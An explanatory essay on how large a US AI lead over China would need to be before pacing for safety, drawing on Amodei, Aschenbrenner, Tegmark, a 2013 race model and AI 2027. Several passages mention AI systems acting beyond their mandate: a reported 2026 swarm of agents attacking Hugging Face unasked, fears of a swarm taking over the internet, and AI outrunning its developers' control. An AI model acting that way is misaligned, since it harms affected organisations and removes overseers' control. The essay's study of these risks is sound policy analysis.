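# How large an AI lead democracies would need before slowing down: the figures and conditions proposed

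## What the argument claims and how a lead is counted

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and the American companies are ahead. Some advocates of American, or more broadly democratic, leadership in AI want to keep that lead partly for safety. They argue that it would give the leader time, some of which could be used to make AI safe before making it more powerful. The argument combines two aims that otherwise conflict, staying ahead of China and being careful. It depends on how large the lead has to be, how much of it the leader can give up, and what would start or end a slowdown.

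The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The lead is how far the most capable American or allied systems are ahead of the most capable Chinese ones, usually measured in months. A country spends its lead when it lets the lead shrink to gain time for safety work. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without halting development. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a more practical form of pacing, in which companies run frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance under a cap on research compute, and continue deploying AI to users.

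### The argument in four steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a compact version in February 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. It comes down to this:

1. Powerful AI is dangerous if its developers rush it.
2. A developer that is level with its rival cannot afford to slow down, because the rival would pull ahead.
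3. A developer that is well ahead can afford to slow down, because it will still be ahead afterwards.
4. So democracies should first build a lead and then spend part of it on safety.

Step 1 depends on speed itself being dangerous. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems have begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and that this process, recursive self-improvement, could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they build. He also pointed to an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. Step 1 also requires that extra time be useful. Amodei thinks it is useful now but was not in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone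 to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong.

The case for step 2 is that AI has so much economic and military value that two evenly matched countries would both find it rational to keep developing it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition among Western companies is easier to handle, since one law can bind them all. No authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China. He allowed that a truly convincing demonstration that AI endangers civilisation might change both governments' minds, but in early 2025 he did not think anyone had one.

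To illustrate step 3, he said, "Let's say we're two years ahead," and suggested that America could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. He said of the whole approach that "it may be futile". Step 3 also establishes only that the leader *can* slow down. Never slowing down would be consistent with the first three steps, which leads to the charge that the argument can always be used to call for a larger lead.

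Step 4 depends on how a country builds its lead, which it can do by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expects some of both but prefers the second, because speeding up leaves a country less time to be careful. His main tool is export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These work slowly. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that tighter controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In the 2025 interview, he had placed the critical period of the contest in 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. On those dates, the lead would still be growing when the leader most needs to use it, so the two phases of "first build, then spend" would overlap.

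### Four quantities that share a unit

People who argue about "the lead" may have any of four numbers in mind, all of them in months or years.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has measured the existing lead. It found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Later estimates mostly fall within that range.

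How large a lead a country would need before slowing down is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so no benchmark can supply the number. Amodei offered two years as an example. His 2026 essay calls for a lead "as large as possible", which isn't a specific figure. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any pacing, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None of them had a clear answer.

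In Amodei's example, the leader would spend six months of a 24-month lead, or a quarter.

The last item is the extra time safety researchers want. In the 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The year or two that Amodei would like is longer than the seven-month lead that Epoch measured. A country that used its entire lead would still fall at least five months short. If it used only a quarter, as in his 2025 example, it would need a lead of four years to gain one extra year and eight years to gain two. These figures somewhat overstate the lead he would need, because he hopes to get some of the time through agreements with other governments, which would not use up the lead. But no measured lead is long enough to provide all of the time without such agreements.

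Readers can also easily mistake forecasts of what better policy could achieve for the lead that the United States has or needs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the lead in 2026 at about eight months and the best case at over two years. The larger figure depends on tighter export controls and on success against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

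Parrack holds that America's real advantage is in compute, about nine to one, and that its few months' lead in research matters less. He may be right, but working out how long America could slow down requires a lead measured in months, and converting a compute advantage into months requires a model of how compute turns into progress.

### Looking back and looking forward

"Seven months ahead" can mean that the follower now has what the leader had seven months ago, or that the follower will take seven more months to reach what the leader has now. Most published figures are of the first kind because they can be worked out from the existing record, while the second kind is always a forecast. In July 2026, for instance, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as frontier companies' closed models from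 four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The two can differ a good deal on the same day. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released a model called GLM 5.2. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that a comparable Western model had come out about four months before. Elon Musk expected China to match the existing frontier by early the next year, at least seven months away, though Zhipu's co-founder replied that it "won't take that long". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* uses the past gap to predict the future one. It says China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago, so people should expect whatever worries them about today's best American AI to come from China about six months later. That inference is sound only if the speed of progress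 stays the same.

The pace of AI progress has not stayed the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on that scale since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that do not use the newer "reasoning" methods. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by about 90%. Suppose that a leader built up a 7-point advantage while advancing at 6 points a year. It passed the follower's present level 14 months ago, so the lead counted backward is 14 months. If both sides now switch to 14 points a year, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months, so the lead counted forward is six months, although the gap is still 7 points. If progress slowed down instead, the forward figure would be the larger one.

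The time left before a rival catches up also depends on the day the count starts. IFP estimated a lag of about eight months, and expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Because Mythos had already existed for some time, that left the United States about four months to prepare, rather than the full eight.

Flaws in the underlying tests make both counts less reliable. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. Release dates also understate the lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason,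 as a personal estimate. The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the lag looks like five months. But the interval around Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of an OpenAI model from January 2025 and another from December, three months after Qwen3-Max.

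### What a month contains

How far ahead a lead of a given number of months puts the leader's systems depends on how fast AI is improving. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, put its doubling time in early 2026 at 4 and 4.5 months. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, a 7-month lead is a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so the follower's systems would manage three-hour tasks when the leader's manage ten-hour ones. With a doubling time of 7 months, the same lead would be a factor of 2.

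When AI progress is faster, the same lead in months is a larger lead in capability. Whether months or capability is the better measure depends on what the lead is for. Safety research takes calendar time, so a month of lead gives it the same time at any pace of progress. Military or economic advantage depends on how much better the leader's systems are, so giving up a month loses more of it when progress is faster. Faster progress therefore strengthens the point made by David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, whom 80,000 Hours quotes as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

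Published figures for a lead in months do not always match those in points. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, and by 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Whether a lead is large enough could therefore depend on whether the condition is set in months or in points.

### How much delay a lead buys

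In the simplest case, the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its full speed. The follower continues at full speed, and its progress doesn't depend on the leader's. Each month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes f, so the lead shrinks by 1 − f. The two reach parity after L/(1 − f) months. By then the leader is (1 − f) × L/(1 − f) = L months behind where it would have been at full speed. The table assumes a lead of seven months.

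| Leader's speed | Months until parity | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28 | 7 months |
| Half | 14 | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9.3 | 7 months |
| Full stop | 7 | 7 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not increase the total delay. The leader can also end the slowdown before its rivals catch up, keeping part of its lead. In Amodei's example, America would give up six months of a 24-month lead. At half speed, this would take a year and leave America 18 months ahead.

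Delay is most valuable before AI reaches the dangerous level of capability, which makes the timing tighter than the table suggests. Suppose the leader is three months from that level at full speed and has a seven-month lead. At half speed it would reach the level after six months, gaining only three months of delay. To gain all seven, it would have to slow to three tenths of full speed and reach the level after ten months, at the same time as the follower. A leader that waits too long to slow down must either slow sharply or leave part of its lead unused.

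This holds only under several assumptions, one of which is that both sides progress equally fast at full speed. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in September 2026. By Mozilla's figures, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones but were doubling their time horizon every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates lasted, open models would catch up in about 11 months even without a slowdown. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the open-closed gap only roughly matches the gap between China and America, so the calculation is a reason to question the assumption of equal speed but a weak forecast.

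The fraction f is a share of progress, but a regulator can limit compute more easily. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives a company about 1.9 times the research speed. If the same relation held for cuts, a company that gave up half its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed. The leader must also be able to return to full speed when it wants. It must keep its secrets too, because a rival that stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could erase the lead at once.

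The assumption most open to doubt is that the follower progresses independently. Chinese companies gain from fast-following, which means progressing more cheaply by using what the leader has built or shown, through distillation, published ideas, purchased data or theft. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. *America First* (2026) suggests, in what it calls speculation, that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slower American progress need not let China take over.

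The formula can allow for such dependence. If the follower's speed falls to a fraction g of full speed when the leader slows, the two sides reach parity after L/(g − f) months. With a seven-month lead, a leader at half speed and a follower at three quarters, that is 28 months, and the delay gained is 14 months, twice the lead. If the follower slows as much as the leader, it never catches up. The simple case, in which the follower stays at full speed, is therefore pessimistic about slowing down, as long as the two sides' full speeds are equal.

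### What a testable condition must state

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of Amodei's case: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" A slow-down condition, a stated fact or threshold that obliges the leader to slow once it is met, has to answer those questions and a few more. An outsider can check it only if it states five things:

1. the measure of the lead, including the tests, the models that count, and whether the count looks back or forward;
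2. the threshold on that measure;
3. the action that follows, such as a cap on research compute;
4. who decides that the leader has reached the threshold;
5. what ends the slowdown.

The fifth item is a resume condition, which might be a safety test that the leader's systems pass or a floor below which the lead must not fall. A ceiling is weaker because it limits how long a slowdown may last but does not set when one must begin. Qian quotes an example from Amodei, who said that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have".

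A condition can also depend on danger alone, regardless of the lead. IFP proposes "if-then" commitments for automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would draw up guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk. Crossing one would trigger "consideration" of moving researchers and compute into safety work, stronger public defences and wider use of existing AI, but would not require the move. The proposal leaves the thresholds to be set later.

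Filling in all five requires no new science. Suppose the government's testers compare the best Chinese and American models every quarter on private tests. If, for two quarters running, the best Chinese model has scored no higher than the best American model of 12 months earlier, American companies cut their research to half speed. The commerce secretary certifies the result. The companies return to full speed when the lead is down to eight months. By simple arithmetic, the slowdown would last eight months and delay American research by four months. Every number in this imaginary condition is open to dispute, but anyone could tell whether it had been met.

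## Early rules and the first figures, 2013 to 2024

The claim that a lead can leave room for caution is older than the current rivalry with China. Three researchers put it into a mathematical model in 2013, and in 2018 OpenAI wrote a rule about when it would stop competing. Well-known figures for the American lead over China appeared in 2024.

### A model of caution in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

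A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The three then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the version closest to the contest between America and China, every team knows every other team's capability. If Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the second team, the leader's safety is

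s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

This follows from the second team's choice. To overtake the leader, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e when the leader succeeds, which happens with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, but no higher, without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

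The lead here is in units of capability, where one unit is the advantage a team would get from abandoning all its precautions. Converting this to months takes an extra assumption. If full precautions would delay a developer by 12 months, one unit equals 12 months, and the leader's risk of causing a disaster is as follows.

| Leader's lead | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
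| 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

With the three-month lead and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could win by cutting its own safety to 0.25, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Staying behind is also worth 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.35 and staying behind only 0.30, so the rival would overtake.

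In the model, therefore, a leader that takes full precautions needs a lead of e times the delay they cause, where e is the level of enmity. With e = 1, it can give up exactly as much time as it is ahead, which matches the simple calculation in the previous section. With lower enmity it can give up more than its whole lead, because the rival also fears a disaster and prefers to let a careful leader win. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. If the model is applied to the present contest, the required lead depends on how much China would mind an American success, and America could reduce it by making that success less threatening.

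The number of competitors also affects the risk. If e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field. In this model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival. An American company seven months ahead of China but one month ahead of another American company could take only one month's worth of precautions at e = 1, unless a law or an agreement held the domestic rival back.

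The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. Suppose there are two teams, enmity (e) is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the average risk is zero if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It is 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if everyone knows everything. Teams cut their precautions when they can see that a rival is close. This is a problem for a testable slow-down condition, which requires public measurement of the lead. But the result isn't general, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Companies also publish their test scores already, so keeping capabilities unknown is hardly an option.

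The model's main limitation as a guide to policy is that each team chooses its safety level once, for the whole race. A leader can't hurry through the early years, slow down near the dangerous part and then speed up again, which is what advocates of using a lead to slow down have in mind. The follower in the model also gains nothing by copying the leader.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the project having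 "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's clause is an early written stopping condition, and it has several of the elements that a testable condition needs. The measure is another project's chance of success within two years, the threshold is 50%, and the action is to stop competing and help. The clause doesn't specify who judges the probability, who decides whether a project is safety-conscious enough to qualify, or what would release OpenAI from the arrangement. Because the measure is a forecast, two honest forecasters could easily put the same project at 30% and 60%.

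OpenAI wrote the rule for a company that is behind, so it does not require a leader to slow down and specifies no size of lead. A company can leave a race more easily than a country can. Its staff can join the other project, and if both companies are American, they answer to the same courts and regulators. The equivalent between countries would be the United States helping a careful Chinese project finish first, which is close to the opposite of what advocates of a democratic lead want.

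It is hard to tell whether OpenAI considers itself bound by the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described it as a promise to assist others instead of racing them late in AGI development. On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published new principles without the clause, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* also reports that they do not mention stepping aside. But OpenAI still had the old Charter, including the clause, on its website in June 2026.

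By then the example trigger no longer seemed remote. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. But his forecast covers all developers together, and the clause applies only if one particular careful rival is close to building AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). He expected AI systems to automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that controlling such systems was an unsolved but solvable problem, and that things could easily go wrong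 during such fast progress.

*Situational Awareness* describes a healthy lead for the democracies as "say 2 years". It contrasts this with a two-month lead, which would leave "no margin at all for safety" because the United States, fearing a Chinese intelligence explosion, would go through its own at full speed. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it. For example, it could delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that its systems were safe, or it could move a large fraction of its compute from making AI more capable to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

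He doesn't derive the two years or the six months from anything. Amodei used the same two numbers in his interview the following February.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. If the intelligence explosion were rapid, he thought a lead of months might be enough.

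These military figures matter for safety because they suggest how much of its lead a country would have to keep. If a one-year lead is decisive, a country two years ahead could spend 12 months on safety, double the time in Aschenbrenner's example, and still have a decisive lead. If a few months are enough, it could spend even longer. Aschenbrenner does not draw this conclusion, and his figures can also support the opposite one. If a few months are decisive, a country that overestimates its lead by that much and then slows down could fall decisively behind.

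Aschenbrenner gives no guidance for leads between two months and two years. The leads that Epoch AI later measured, from four to 14 months, all fall in that range. In the 2013 model, a leader in this range could take some precautions, and even a leader two months ahead could take a few. If full precautions took six months and e = 1, a two-month lead would leave time for a third of them. Aschenbrenner's "no margin at all" for a two-month lead is stricter. It may also be more realistic, because the teams in the model know the size of the lead exactly, while real estimates are often uncertain by more than two months.

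In the chapter where he makes this case, he doesn't say when the slowdown must begin. Safety "may require us to slow down at some critical moments", he writes, and the leader could use its lead to do so "if necessary". He doesn't specify what test result would make it necessary or say who would decide. The middle of the intelligence explosion is at least a stage of development, but people can't tell when they are halfway through a process of unknown length.

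His most definite condition concerns diplomacy. If and when it becomes clear that the United States will win decisively, he wants it to offer China a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He thinks a treaty before that point would be unstable. In his account, the arms control of the 1980s worked because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so cheating could not change the balance. But a country that secretly restarted its AI programme might gain a decisive advantage within months.

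This implies a kind of threshold, in which the lead is large enough once China's leaders can see that they will lose. But that depends on their judgement, which Washington could be sure of only after making the offer. It is also a condition for negotiating, which could come well after the leading side most needs to slow down.

Any lead would also depend on secrecy. Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years America's better algorithms might give it as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He expected China to steal them unless American companies improved their security, and feared that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. If China then had the same technology and took fewer precautions, it could get through the intelligence explosion first. By this reasoning, if America paused for six months after a serious theft, China could overtake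 it.

### Amodei's entente

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

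The proposal describes the lead only as "clear", without giving a size in months or any other unit, and it does not include a slowdown. Amodei wanted the lead so that democracies could set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. He hoped democracies could turn a temporary advantage into a durable one.

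The entente needs a lead large enough to persuade rivals to give up, and months spent on safety would reduce that lead. The lead would have to be large enough for both purposes, but in 2024 Amodei gave no figure for either. Anthropic later said it hoped for a "commanding lead by 2028" but did not say how large that lead would be.

Under the 2013 model, sharing the benefits of AI, as Amodei proposes, would lower enmity because China would lose less from an American success. The leader could then be more cautious with the same lead. The military superiority he also proposes would probably raise enmity and leave less room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity, which is closer to Amodei's offer to share benefits than to his pursuit of military superiority.

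### The first objections

Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, published a rebuttal the same month. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argued that the entente would almost certainly lead China to try to match it, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

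Tegmark's disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how long control will take. Aschenbrenner's example was a delay of six months, while Tegmark says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. If the work takes 20 years, a two-year lead would cover a tenth of it, and no country could realistically build a lead long enough to cover the rest. If it takes six months, even the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured might be just enough. Neither man shows how he got his number, so the dispute does not settle how large the lead should be. The answer could differ by a factor of 40 depending on how hard the technical problem is.

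Tegmark proposed to "go full steam ahead" with tool AI, his term for controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to give quantitative guarantees before releasing AGI. He compared this to the rule that jet engines must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. For potentially uncontrollable AGI, the standards would also cover development. Once America and China each had such standards, he expected them to work together to harmonise the standards and press other countries to follow.

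Tegmark's condition for slowing down doesn't depend on the size of the lead. AGI stays on hold until a developer proves that it is controllable. He doesn't say what probability of failure would be acceptable for AGI, but the structure of his condition is clearer than anything in the entente proposal. However, the condition may be impossible to meet. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* doubted that anyone could give confident quantitative guarantees even for o1-preview, then a recent OpenAI model, and asked whether the West should abandon that whole line of technology. Another commenter sketched a plan for aligning AGI. Tegmark objected that the plan contained no limits on the risk, and that it would be "crazy" to launch AGI without them when regulators demand them for aeroplanes and reactors. The commenter replied that formal proofs were unnecessary and that several imperfect layers of protection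 would be better.

The same commenter suggested that supporters of the entente may simply fear permanent authoritarian rule more than they fear losing control of AI. Tegmark answered that building AGI would still make no sense for them without a convincing plan to control it. Both countries could develop controllable tools and continue to deter each other, as they do now. A third participant made the useful point that the two dangers are linked. People can impose a permanent dictatorship with AI only if they keep control of the AI, so

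P(dictatorship) = P(dictatorship, given control) × P(control).

If the chance of keeping control of AI is 20%, and a dictatorship would follow in half of those cases, the chance of dictatorship is 10% and the chance of losing control is 80%. If the chance of keeping control is 90%, the chance of dictatorship rises to 45% and the chance of losing control falls to 10%. Two people who agree about the Chinese government can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how likely engineers are to keep AI under control.

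Another commenter asked Tegmark what would make him support an entente. The commenter thought that if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had considerably worse safety plans than the Americans, the United States would have to try to build AGI first or hope that China changed course. In his essay, Tegmark names no evidence that would lead him to support an entente, so his case for cooperation, like the case for a lead, has no stated threshold.

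An early reply to Aschenbrenner questioned the timing of his plan, which relied on automated researchers, perhaps a hundred million of them, to solve the problem of control. The respondent agreed that this might be better than the status quo, but saw no clear signal for when a developer should stop making these systems more capable and put safety first. A slightly more capable model would also be a slightly better safety researcher, so a developer could always find a safety reason for one more improvement. A two-year lead gives the developer time to stop, but doesn't help it decide when to do so.

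The respondent also distinguished leading in AI from building superintelligence. A democracy that is ahead can gain large benefits, from better information security to advances in robotics, and the respondent clearly preferred a democracy to get them. But if nobody has learned to control superintelligence, it may hardly matter who builds it first, because the result could be equally bad for everyone. On this view, a leader should not build superintelligence until it knows how to control it. The respondent asked where the line lies between a useful automated researcher and a system that nobody should build, and did not claim to know.

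## Two years ahead, six months spent: proposals of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and published the weights. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and the American lead looked much less secure. Over the rest of the year, several writers proposed figures for how much of a lead a careful country or company might give up, ranging from a few days to the whole lead.

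### How R1 changed views of the lead

Mark Beall said in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that China's breakthroughs had "erased our lead", and that DeepSeek's models matched what American models could do "merely months ago", at a tenth of the cost. The second claim implies that the United States still had a short lead of some months.

Amodei was calmer when he spoke to ChinaTalk in February. He said the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that curve when compared with models from six months to a year earlier. He thought the real news was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that, by his count, could build models at or near the frontier.

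The two accounts imply similar leads but differ on cost. If costs fall fourfold a year, a given result costs a quarter as much after one year and a tenth as much after about 20 months. So if Beall's "tenth" is right and the American models were at most a year old, DeepSeek spent no more than 40% of what the trend predicts. A follower that efficient could keep catching up with far fewer chips, and export controls would delay it less than their supporters hope. If Amodei is right, DeepSeek spent about what the trend predicts to reach a level that others had already reached, and would need many more chips to go further.

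Amodei cited an estimate by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. He said that export controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, some of them through smuggling, but that they could stop it from getting a million, because that many would cost tens of billions of dollars and perhaps close to $100 billion. He therefore saw R1 as a reason to tighten the controls, while others saw it as a sign that the controls had failed.

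### Amodei's two years and six months

Amodei had already defended export controls in his January essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". ChinaTalk quotes the essay's claim that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He said in the interview that he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private, because what mattered was that a Chinese company had built a strong model.

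In the interview, Amodei also explained how a lead could serve safety. Interviewer Jordan Schneider said Amodei had warned for years about the dangers of a race, and asked how he had come to support export controls. Amodei replied that he had long thought America should stay ahead and was only now talking about it. That isn't quite right, since his October 2024 essay had called for a democratic advantage. The interview did add the idea of a slowdown, which the essay had not included.

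Amodei began with American legislation. Opponents of AI safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". He proposed changing that situation by using export controls to create an American lead over China. The United States could then adopt rules that would be too risky at parity. On this account, the lead would allow for regulation at home as well as any pause that a company might choose. His example of a two-year lead with six months spent on safety shows roughly how much delay it might allow.

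If the two sides are level, he said, America faces two dangers at once: China may build something unsafe, and it may use what it builds to dominate. He called this a dilemma "where there are no options". He already had some evidence of the first danger. Anthropic had tested whether models would provide hard-to-find information about biological weapons, and DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other it had tested, with no safeguards at all against providing it. He thought models were not yet dangerous in this way but might be within a year or so.

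A lead postpones the first danger but doesn't remove it. If America is two years ahead and uses six months of that lead, China reaches the same level 18 months after America does, and its system may be no safer than before. Amodei answered that the leader should use its position to negotiate some kind of international governance, and that this would go better from a position of strength. He wants the remaining 18 months partly for these negotiations, but he didn't explain why they would need 18 months rather than six or 36.

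Besides conceding that the plan might be futile, Amodei gave several reasons to doubt it. He recommended aiming for a two-year lead, as in his example, and thought a longer one "isn't feasible". Even a two-year lead depended on stopping China from stealing the most powerful models for two years, which he called "quite challenging". Anthropic was then at the second level of its security scale, which he described as strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company. Only the fourth and fifth levels protected against theft by governments.

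Schneider objected that a government whose own emails and phone calls were open to Chinese spies could hardly protect AI models. Amodei hoped that American counterintelligence would help, and that the models would become good at defending computer systems. He added that a thief could easily run a stolen model but would find it much harder to use it to build the next one. If so, a theft might erase only part of America's lead.

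Another objection, which Schneider attributed to the chipmaker Nvidia, is that export controls give Chinese chipmakers more customers and help them improve. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought this would be too late to matter.

His example lacks most of what would make a condition testable. He didn't say how to measure the two years, who would decide that America had reached them, or whether the six months meant a full stop, slower research or longer testing before release. Six months works as a ceiling on the delay, but he named no safety result that would end it early or show that it had been long enough. Nor did he say what a country with a shorter lead should do. His example fits at least three different rules, which agree at 24 months and nowhere else in this table:

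| Lead | Spend a quarter of the lead | Spend six months | Spend only what exceeds 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.75 months | 6 months | Nothing |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | Nothing |
| 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

With a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI later measured, the first rule allows a delay of about seven and a half weeks, and the second allows one that uses up nearly the whole lead. The third rule is the most demanding. Amodei believed that no lead could exceed two years, so this rule would allow a slowdown only when America's lead was within six months of that limit.

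### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues imagined a leader that has a far smaller lead and must decide whether to slow down. Their month-by-month scenario splits into two endings, one in which the leader slows down and one in which it races on. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The five writers meant it as a forecast rather than a recommendation, although they say slowing down is the better choice. They now expect the events to come later than 2027.

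The American leader is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. China then brings its best researchers together in one project, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, although it has 10% of the world's AI compute to OpenBrain's 20%.

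Two months of research brings a lot of progress at that point in the story. In September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, speeds up research on algorithms about 50 times, so two months would equal more than eight years at the ordinary pace, if OpenBrain did not reach the limits of its methods first. In August, China's systems speed up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain, so DeepCent could need more than two months to match the progress OpenBrain made in the last two.

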